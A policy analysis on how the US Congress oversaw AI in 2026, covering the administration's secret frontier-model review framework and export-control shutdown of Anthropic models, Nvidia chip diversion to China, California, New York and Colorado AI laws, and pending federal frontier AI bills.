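Audits and spending figures help Congress only if someone there follows up on them. In 2026 members of Congress questioned the Trump administration about its control over the release of frontier models and about Nvidia chips that had reached China. As far as is publicly known, they learned almost nothing about the models but a good deal about the chips, although the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, could have pursued both.

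### From a letter to a contempt vote

Congress can put increasing pressure on an agency or company that doesn't want to answer.

| Step | Who can start it | What happens if the recipient refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | Any member | Nothing, unless a committee takes it up |
| Briefing | Any member can ask, though agencies usually put committee leaders first | Nothing |
| Hearing or interview | The committee's chair | The committee can subpoena the witness |
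| Subpoena | The chair alone or a vote of the committee, depending on its rules | The committee can propose a finding of contempt |
| Contempt | A majority of the committee, then of the full chamber | Prosecutors may bring charges, or the chamber may sue |
| Referral for a suspected crime, such as lying to Congress | A committee or any member | The Justice Department decides whether to act |

Contempt of Congress carries up to a year in jail, and two former Trump advisers, Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, each served four months for it in 2024. But the Justice Department answers to the president and generally doesn't prosecute officials who withhold information on the president's orders. The House can sue instead, but that is slow. It subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and didn't hear from him until June 2021. Contempt is therefore a much stronger threat against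 a company than against a serving official.

The minority party can't schedule a hearing, but it can call its own witnesses for at least one day of a hearing the majority holds. It can also win a subpoena vote if a few members of the majority defect. In July 2025, three Republicans on a House subcommittee joined Democrats in voting to subpoena the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein.

Two laws also give the minority party some access to records. Any seven members of the House oversight committee, or five of the Senate's homeland security committee, can demand information from an agency, but courts haven't settled whether they can sue to get it. The 2018 export-control law requires the Commerce Department to share information it collects under that law with the responsible committees if the chair or the senior minority member asks.

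### How the government came to control model releases

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that it could help attackers as well as defenders. The White House drafted an order that would have given the government 90 days to review such models. Trump rejected the draft over concerns that it would stifle innovation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had recently left his post as the president's AI adviser, reportedly dropped his opposition once the review period was shortened to 30 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

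Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) credits America's lead in AI partly to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation. The order gave agencies until 1 August to write a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the framework covered, and the tests used to decide this could be classified (Fortune, 2026).

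On 12 June, long before the framework was ready, the Commerce Department issued its export-control order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours, according to a letter from five U.S. senators (2026). The department cited an undisclosed security concern, which officials later described as a narrow jailbreak, a way of tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. An official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

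The department and Anthropic then negotiated in private for 18 days. On 26 June the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 by 1 July, as Bove reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose identities it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request. It added that it didn't want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

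On 4 August officials went through the draft AI model evaluation framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). By early September the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for the records (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government soon produced 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In November it refused to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

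### Licensing without a statute

Critics with different politics call this a licensing system that Congress never approved. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concedes that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that together the steps do, because every developer now knows what happened to Anthropic. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order an involuntary preapproval regime in practice. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls it a "licensing system in disguise" and objects that the government justified the controls on Anthropic with verbal evidence and no report of an expert evaluation.

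The administration's main answer is the order's statement that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It can also argue that the controls on Anthropic came from a separate power over exports, which Congress did grant, and that it lifted them within weeks.

The system is voluntary on paper, as the administration says, because no known rule forbids a developer from releasing a model without approval. But the critics have the better argument in practice, because a company that ignores an official's objection risks having the Commerce Department remove its model from the market the same day. If a developer released a covered model against official advice and suffered no penalty, that would be good evidence that the system is voluntary. But outsiders wouldn't recognise such a case, because they don't know which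 models the framework covers or what advice officials gave.

Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out a bad motive for the June order. In February the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop contract limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge blocked that designation in March. Allies of the administration deny that the dispute influenced the June order, but Congress can't check this without seeing the evidence and correspondence behind the order.

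A proper licensing law would at least set standards, deadlines and a right of appeal. The June order could make such a law easier to write, because it directs agencies to build a benchmark for recognising dangerous models, as NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that the administration could fix some of the problems itself, but that only legislation would bind future administrations.

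### What lawmakers asked for and what they got

On 3 August five Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly) sent nine questions to six senior officials and gave them 30 days to reply. They asked what standards and legal powers the administration was using, who made the decisions, how a company could contest one, and whether officials had told developers to change a model under threat of a penalty. The senators offered to accept a classified annex, which removed classification as a reason not to answer. They also argued that the review of frontier models ultimately needs a statute.

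The administration doesn't appear to have replied publicly. In October two Democratic senators wrote again, this time about the industry's influence on the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). A week later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed among the unknowns which models the framework covers and who has access to it. Officials may have told some lawmakers more in classified briefings.

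The 132 pages Protect Democracy received may not have been very useful, but they are more than the senators are known to have received. The nonprofit had an advantage because the Freedom of Information Act lets requesters sue for records, whereas a senator's letter creates no legal right to them. Senators can also file these requests, and should probably do so when they send their letters.

Republican leaders showed little interest in going further. In September, House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Later that month, Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

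A willing majority on the Senate Banking Committee could have demanded much more by subpoenaing the Commerce Department for the June order, the evidence behind it and the messages exchanged with Anthropic. If the department had refused, a contempt vote would probably not have forced it to comply.

The companies would have been easier to subpoena. Several of them had seen the framework, and they can't count on the Justice Department to protect them from a contempt charge as it protects officials. The administration could have asked a court to block the subpoena, as it did in 1976 when a House subcommittee demanded wiretap records from AT&T. But it would then have had to explain to a judge why Congress may not see rules that the administration had already shown to the companies.

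Elizabeth Warren, the Banking Committee's senior Democrat, had an option besides letters even though her party was in the minority. She could have used the 2018 export-control law to request what Anthropic had submitted to the department. The law probably doesn't cover officials' advice to one another, so she might have learned what the company told the government but not why the government acted.

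In November, the Associated Press reported that the government's model testers at CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). Informal reporting may leave few documents, so a committee that wanted to know who directs the tests would have to question the staff under oath.

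### Nvidia's chips in China

US export rules restrict sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, and lawmakers of both parties spent months writing to the Commerce Department about chips getting around those rules. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House's China committee, asked about claims that chips sold to a Chinese company had ended up with the Chinese military, according to JD Supra. In March 2026 Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to pause export licences for Nvidia chips bound for China and Southeast Asia.

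By December the main concern was Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had bought Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had not disclosed a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence.

On 1 December two House committees questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours. He first said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. By the end he had agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted there, according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, quoted in Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026). The committee's Republicans reported that Huang didn't know or couldn't recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, or why it had stopped.

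Two days later, Huang publicly told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had followed the law and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them. Republican Senator Pete Ricketts called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The committee's Republican chair, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all relevant records (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

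The most useful questions are about the government. Nvidia says the Commerce Department never sent it an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after the department's investigators asked for its sales records. Scott has told Lutnick to preserve the department's files and to list every such letter since January 2025. That list would help establish whether the department warned Nvidia. If the order to Anthropic took the same legal form, the list should include it too.

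The committee has also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December. The White House said on 2 December that he would testify, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026). In June Warren had asked Scott for a hearing on AI policy with Lutnick and the Treasury secretary, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Banking Chairman Scott to Hold Additional AI Hearing* (2026). Her seat on the committee was the same in December, but by then the chair also wanted answers from Lutnick.

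So far, oversight has mostly produced information. On 7 December, a transcript revealed that Nvidia's top lawyer had told Congress about "non-public" conditions the company accepted from Chinese regulators to get a key deal approved, according to PBS News' *Nvidia and China agreed to ‘non-public’ conditions for key technology, testimony shows* (2026). Nvidia has also created new compliance posts and deployed a system to help locate its chips, though Huang conceded that some customers and countries might not accept it.

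Congress deserves only part of the credit for this. Prosecutors were already investigating chip smuggling and had subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, and reporters had uncovered much of the story. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The House committees are also short of time, because their subpoenas expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027.

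### Friendlier inquiries in Washington and London

The Senate had no specific failure to investigate in its best-known AI hearings. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. From September to December that year the Democratic majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held nine closed forums with more than 150 executives, researchers and campaigners. Nobody testified under oath at the forums, and at the first one senators had to submit their questions in writing.

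In May 2024, Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap that proposed $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and left most questions of regulation to the committees. Congress has passed no frontier AI law since. The forums may still have served their stated purpose of teaching senators, but they also let companies support regulation in general without committing to any particular rule.

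In Britain, the House of Commons science and technology committee opened an inquiry into AI governance in October 2022. Its interim report in August 2023 urged ministers to introduce a focused AI bill in the next session of Parliament. The Conservative government declined, preferring to rely on existing regulators.

The committee's final report came out in May 2024, days before Parliament dissolved for an election. It asked the government to name any developers that had refused to let the AI Safety Institute test their models before release. The new Labour government responded to the report and said it intended to legislate for the most powerful models, but Britain still has no such law.

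British governments normally reply to a committee's report within about two months. American officials are under no similar obligation, so they can leave nine questions from five senators unanswered indefinitely. However, a British committee can do little about a reply it dislikes, because the government's majority controls what the Commons does next. Replies that give reasons are still worth having, and Congress could require them by law when a set number of committee members sign the questions.

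### What made officials and companies answer

| Inquiry | Support from the majority | Access to hidden facts | Possible next step | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of model releases | Little visible support | Framework and evidence secret | Few options for the minority | No known public answers |
| Nvidia | Strong, from both parties | Sworn testimony and preserved records | Subpoenas and criminal referral | Admissions, and a promise that Lutnick would testify |
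| Senate hearings and forums, 2023 | Strong | Only what guests chose to share | No specific threat | A roadmap but no frontier law |
| British AI inquiry | Strong, across parties | Mostly voluntary evidence | A reply from ministers | A promise to legislate but no law |

Majority support mattered most in the two 2026 cases, but the friendlier inquiries also had it and achieved less. Those inquiries had no failure to investigate, and vague answers carried no penalty. Four cases are too few to show how much each condition contributes, especially since the Nvidia inquiry met nearly all of them at once. That inquiry also attracted far more press attention than a dispute over a testing framework.

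Legislators' access to secret material depends partly on their staff. Members of Congress don't need security clearances, but their aides do, and in practice the executive decides which classified programmes to brief them on. A senator who sees a classified framework for an hour, without an aide who understands model testing, will struggle to judge it. A committee could ask that a cleared technical aide from each party attend every such briefing.

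Expert staff would have helped in both 2026 cases. To judge whether a jailbreak justified shutting down two models, someone working for Congress would need to reproduce it and test whether other models had the same weakness. When Huang couldn't recall how many chips Megaspeed had bought, an analyst with Nvidia's sales records could have supplied the number. Congress used to have its own Office of Technology Assessment but stopped funding it in 1995.

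### A vote before the government deploys AI

In all these inquiries, the executive could carry on as before if Congress did nothing. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026), a proposal from the Institute for Law and AI, would reverse that default for the government's most dangerous uses of AI. Congress would ban AI from certain "Protected Use Cases" and then vote on exceptions one system at a time. Candidates for the ban include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country.

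A president who wanted an exception to the ban would send Congress a description of the system, its test results, its safeguards and the people allowed to use it. Congress could amend these terms, add an expiry date and specify which later changes to the system are allowed. It would then grant the exception by passing an ordinary law, which avoids the constitutional problem with vetoes by a single chamber. Officials who deliberately broke the ban, and companies that deliberately helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

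O'Keefe argues mainly that human staff limit what a president can do. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse illegal orders or leak information, and they fear prosecution. An obedient AI system would do none of this, and a single one might eventually do the work of a whole department. The Senate already votes on the person who runs a department, so by this reasoning Congress should also vote on a system that could replace most of the department's staff. Lawmakers can examine a finished system, including any design choices they couldn't anticipate when writing a general statute.

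The obvious objection to the proposal is gridlock, since Congress rarely passes AI laws and 41 senators could normally block an exception even for a useful system. O'Keefe accepts that this worry is reasonable but thinks that automating the executive without more congressional oversight would be disastrous. The proposal would exempt "narrow" AI systems as well as testing and development, and would leave many agencies unaffected.

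Those exemptions could become loopholes, because an agency could call a system already in use a test, as ICE did when it relabelled its licence-plate reader a "pilot". A law could make this harder by capping how long a test lasts and how many people it affects, and by barring officials from arresting or charging anyone based on a test's output.

The proposal also calls for a congressional AI research office with separate majority and minority staff, cleared experts and secure computers for examining classified systems. Congress could create this office without adopting the rest of the plan. The office would also help with ordinary oversight, and the president would have less reason to veto it than a ban on the executive's use of AI.

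The full plan would work better with a guaranteed vote. Congress could adopt rules that require both chambers to vote within, say, 60 days of receiving a complete proposal, and let it pass by a simple majority. Opponents would then have to defeat a proposal openly instead of letting it expire in committee. But a party that controlled the White House and both chambers could approve almost anything, so a simple majority would protect the public least when the president's party was strongest. For systems that help decide whom to investigate or prosecute, keeping the Senate's usual 60-vote requirement is probably worth the delay.

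## Why some AI bills become law and others fail

Legislators in 48 US states had introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026 when Transformer published *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, but only California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws. We can learn little from a single failed bill, since it may have had a weak sponsor or run out of time. Comparing bills that the same legislature tried twice, or that a governor would sign only after changes, is more useful because the text varies while the subject and most of the people stay the same.

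### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both of California's frontier AI bills. The legislature passed the first, SB 1047, in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
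| Safeguards | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Whatever the developer's own framework promises |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to switch the model off completely | No duty |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Operators of large computing clusters | Must identify customers who could train a covered model | No duty |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
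| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

In SB 53, Wiener kept the duties to write a safety plan and report incidents, along with protection for whistleblowers, but dropped nearly everything in SB 1047 that would have required someone to judge the model itself. A court applying SB 53 mostly has to decide whether a company did what it promised, whereas under SB 1047 it might have had to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release. SB 53 also reduced the financial risk to companies. Under SB 1047, the maximum first penalty for a model that cost $200 million in computing would have been $20 million.

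In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller ones. This objection can't fully explain the veto, because he later signed SB 53, which is also limited to the largest models.

The companies' positions probably mattered more. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed SB 1047, as did several of California's Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it. A year later it endorsed SB 53. OpenAI and Meta never did, but both spoke favorably of the law after Newsom signed it. By then most of the large developers had voluntarily published safety frameworks, so a law requiring them required little change from these companies.

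Newsom could also cite an expert report. In September 2024 he asked three California-linked academics and policy experts to lead a study, and Bommasani and colleagues delivered the final version in June 2025. It took no position on any bill but recommended public disclosure, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation, incident reporting, and thresholds that the state could revise as the technology changed. It also suggested legal protection for outside researchers who test models.

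The timing suggests that the report shaped the law. In early 2025 SB 53 dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and Wiener added the safety frameworks and incident reports in July, a few weeks after the report came out. But the US Senate had also voted 99–1 against a ban on state AI laws just days before he added them, which removed another reason to wait. Lawmakers didn't take all of the report's advice. In September they deleted a requirement in the July text for outside audits from 2030.

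SB 53 demands less of developers than SB 1047 would have, despite stronger evidence of danger. Bommasani and colleagues described how fast the risks had grown since SB 1047 was vetoed. For example, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists in one test, and the company expected its models would soon be able to help novices create known biological threats. A legislature may need evidence of risk to put a bill on the agenda, but the bill's contents seem to depend more on what the governor and the largest companies will accept.

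### Rewritten in New York, postponed in Colorado

New York's RAISE Act lost the same central clause as SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025, sponsored by Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

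New York governors often sign a bill after lawmakers agree to amend it in the next session. Governor Kathy Hochul made such a deal in December 2025. The 2026 amendments removed the ban, cut the maximum penalties by 90% and replaced much of the text with language from California's law. The sponsors kept their 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and the state gained an office with the power to write rules. This may have been a reasonable trade, since the ban would have been hard to enforce.

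Democrats controlled the governor's office and both chambers in each state, so party conflict can't explain why the bans on release failed. Both governors had to weigh their states' technology industries and the prospect of lawsuits in a way that individual legislators didn't. In 2026, Illinois enacted the yearly audit requirement that California had dropped in 2025. Companies already had to publish frameworks in two large states by then, so requiring audits of them was a smaller step than it would have been in 2024. Three states are thin evidence, but they fit a pattern in which states add duties one at a time.

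Colorado tried to do more at once with its AI Act, which covered AI systems used in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and other important matters. The Act required developers and the organisations using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but asked lawmakers to improve it. The duties were due to start in February 2026. An attempt to rewrite the law failed in May 2025, and in a special session that August, lawmakers delayed the start to 30 June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law, due to start in January 2027, which relies more on telling people about automated decisions and letting them ask for a human review.

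The number of organisations each law covered probably made a difference. A frontier law directly affects perhaps a dozen developers, most of which already employ safety teams. Colorado's law affected employers, banks, hospitals and schools across the state. Many had never assessed an algorithm and could complain to their local legislators. The long delay before the law took effect also gave its opponents two more legislative sessions to change it. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI, which cover uses similar to those in Colorado's law, but its duties for frontier models began on time.

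Federal pressure added to Colorado's difficulties. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws singled out the Colorado act, and the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against the act. But six months after the order, states were regulating AI more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

### Congress before the 2026 election

A bill in Congress can have support from both parties and still never get a floor vote. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in summer 2026 had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The White House sent Congress a blueprint for federal AI legislation in March, but five months later no general framework had left committee (The Sentinel, *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework*, 2026).

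The Speaker largely decides which bills the House votes on, and Mike Johnson didn't want these ones. He said in September that AI companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium on development would cost America its lead over China. Trump called the warnings about AI a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong president. A majority of House members can bypass the Speaker by signing a discharge petition, but members of the Speaker's party seldom sign one.

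The House passed a bill on data centres' electricity costs on 16 September. It would make state regulators consider a standard under which data centres pay the full cost of the new power they need, but the regulators could apparently consider it and then do nothing. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called the bill, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the election, "relatively toothless". Voters can already see the harm in their electricity bills, and the duty on regulators is so light that few people had reason to fight it.

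The Senate seemed closer to an agreement on safety. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. The Republican majority leader, John Thune, was working on one with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee. But by 15 September they hadn't published a text, and Thune's deputy, John Barrasso, didn't expect a vote, according to *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026). Three other Senate bills, from John Kennedy, Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley, had no timetable either (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

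Preemption of state laws was one obstacle. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, wasn't part of the talks and opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. The preemption clause in the House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan also put off some Democrats and safety advocates. Removing the clause would gain some votes but lose others, because developers have less reason to support a federal bill that leaves state laws in place.

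Lawmakers also disagree about which department should be in charge. Obernolte and Trahan would put AI safety in the Commerce Department. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced models, while a bill by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Trahan argues that the public can see what happens at Commerce, whereas AI safety work would be "buried inside the national security apparatus" elsewhere. Each department answers to different committees, so the choice helps decide which committee chairs will oversee frontier AI for years. A broad bill may need several chairs to agree, and any one of them can delay it.

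McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, described a growing willingness among lawmakers to regulate. But while a bill is easy to introduce, a floor vote takes scarce time and forces members to choose between groups they would rather not offend.

### Chip controls in the defence bill

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets policy for the Pentagon. Congress has passed one every year since 1961, because few members want to vote against the military pay provisions and construction projects it contains. Supporters of unrelated bills therefore try to attach them to the NDAA. The House's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also includes a water-projects act, a forestry act and a State Department authorisation.

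Each chamber of Congress prepares its own version of the annual defence bill, then a few leaders negotiate a final text that both chambers vote on, usually with little chance to amend it. If the leaders include a chip bill, its opponents must accept it or vote against the whole defence package, and the president must sign or veto it all. Trump vetoed the act for 2021, partly because it didn't repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits, and Congress overrode him.

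Three chip bills are taking this route. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, the Chip Security Act deals with chip smuggling, and the Match Act deals with chipmaking equipment. In July the three were set to join the Senate's version of the must-pass bill, even though the administration had been loosening some controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Such a bill thus gives Congress a way to legislate against the president's policy.

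Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version of the defence bill in July because of the war in Iran, and the House passed its own by only 216 votes to 212, according to Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. The Business Times (2026) reported on 9 December, in *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, that all three chip bills were in the House's final version and that Congress was on track to pass it within days.

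Attaching a measure to the NDAA doesn't guarantee its success. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to remove a similar chip measure, the Gain AI Act. Republican leaders also tried to use that bill to preempt state AI laws, but gave up. The situation in 2026 was different partly because Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's chair, gave his approval. He first signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

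Hearings with Nvidia's Jensen Huang probably helped an existing coalition move faster. The Business Times credits anger at Huang with winning over lawmakers, but the dates only partly support this. The bills were candidates for the NDAA months before Huang testified, and Scott approved them before the public hearing he chaired. His approval came two days after House committees questioned Huang in private, so that session may have influenced him.

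Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argued that the chip controls would harm the American chip industry and should stay out of the defence bill. Another objection is procedural, that members get little time to read a huge negotiated text. This objection is weaker for these three bills, which had been before Congress for months, than it would be for a 270-page frontier AI law. Chip controls are also easier to attach than such a law would be, because they hurt a few companies, target a foreign rival and don't raise the question of preemption, since states don't run export policy.

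### Stories and expert information

Huang's testimony gave legislators a vivid story about a highly technical subject. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested whether stories make legislators pay more attention to AI policy. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislators, randomly assigning each office to receive a story about AI, expert information, or a plain message. They then tracked whether recipients clicked on the material or signed up for a webinar.

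Stories and expert information each raised engagement by roughly 30% or more over the plain message, and stories did as well as expert information even though the subject was technical. The increase is relative, so if 50 of 1,000 offices would have clicked a link in the plain message, about 65 would click one in a message with a story or a fact sheet.

Random assignment makes this some of the best causal evidence in the field, but a click doesn't show how a legislator will vote, and often an aide reads the email. Congress had plenty of alarming stories in September 2026 and still didn't vote on a safety bill. Advocates can use the finding to get a meeting, but once there they will need an answer on preemption as well as a good story.

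### Who advises the legislators

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that aides often come to him with no instruction beyond "my boss wants to do something on AI". His organisation trains such aides, so he has an interest in the problem, but Congress does lack technical expertise. It relies heavily on outsiders for advice, and many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies it might regulate. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google spent $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million.

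Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give it in-house technical advice, and the office produced about 750 reports over 23 years. Committee leaders requested the studies, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. In 1995 the new Republican majority under Speaker Newt Gingrich stopped funding the office as part of a drive for smaller government. The office cost $22 million a year at the time, about $45 million in today's money.

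The nearest replacement is a science and technology team that GAO set up in 2019, which has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full substitute. Zach Graves, who has argued for reviving the old office, thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million a year. Germany kept its parliamentary technology office, which helped parliament publish a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT's launch.

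Fellowships fill some of the gap. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places them in Congress and federal agencies. Their funding has drawn criticism. *Politico* reported in 2023 that the foundation Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, was paying for Horizon fellows. It also reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through a science association. Nobody seems to have shown that this money changed a bill, and an office without a fellow may depend even more on lobbyists. But fellows usually leave after a year or two and take their knowledge with them, while permanent staff paid by Congress would leave less often.

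Expertise is more likely to improve a bill's text than to win votes for it. In California, an expert report helped Wiener redraft a bill around duties the governor would accept. More expertise wouldn't have removed the main obstacles of 2026, since Johnson had heard the warnings and disagreed with them.

### Democratic majorities from January 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects state laws to keep differing but thinks the new Congress could set a federal standard and toughen oversight. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election, which may be because investors expect stricter rules, though there could be other causes.

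Congress is more certain to increase oversight than to pass the standard. Democrats will choose the committee chairs, so members who could only write letters in 2026 will be able to call hearings and seek subpoenas. Democrats will also control the floor schedule and draft the next defence and spending bills. But a new AI law will usually still need some Republican votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto it. Sponsors of the 11 House bills that cleared committee will have to start again if the bills don't pass before the old Congress ends in early January.

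In *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism* (2016), a study of executive orders from 1905 to 2013, Alexander Bolton and Sharece Thrower conclude that opposition in the legislature restrains a president only when the legislature has the capacity to respond. Before the mid-1940s, when Congress had few staff and weak committees, presidents issued more orders when the other party controlled it. After Congress had strengthened both, presidents issued fewer orders when facing an opposing Congress.

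Their evidence rests largely on one dividing line, and the new staff arrived at about the same time as a world war and a much larger federal government, so the effects are hard to separate. It is also unclear which side of the line Congress is on for AI. It has thousands of aides and experienced investigators, but very few people who could test a frontier model or challenge an official's claim that one is dangerous. If general capacity is enough, we would expect Trump to issue fewer AI orders from 2027. If a legislature needs expertise in AI, he may issue more. Counting orders alone could miss the change, because in 2026 the administration also controlled model releases through an export-control directive and private requests to companies.

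## The bills before the US Congress, tested against the evidence

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three detailed frontier AI bills: the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. None is likely to pass before January, so they matter mainly as rival drafts for the next Congress. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block a dangerous one (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The bills differ over who does the testing and whether a developer has to wait for permission.

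### From a three-year ban to a federal floor

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, Obernolte and Trahan's June discussion draft. The draft would have imposed a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not on laws regulating their use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said the ban would displace California's training-data law, A.B. 2013, and that the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized".

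In return, frontier developers would have had to disclose information about their models, undergo outside checks and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. The draft also authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to LawAI, about nine times its 2026 budget.

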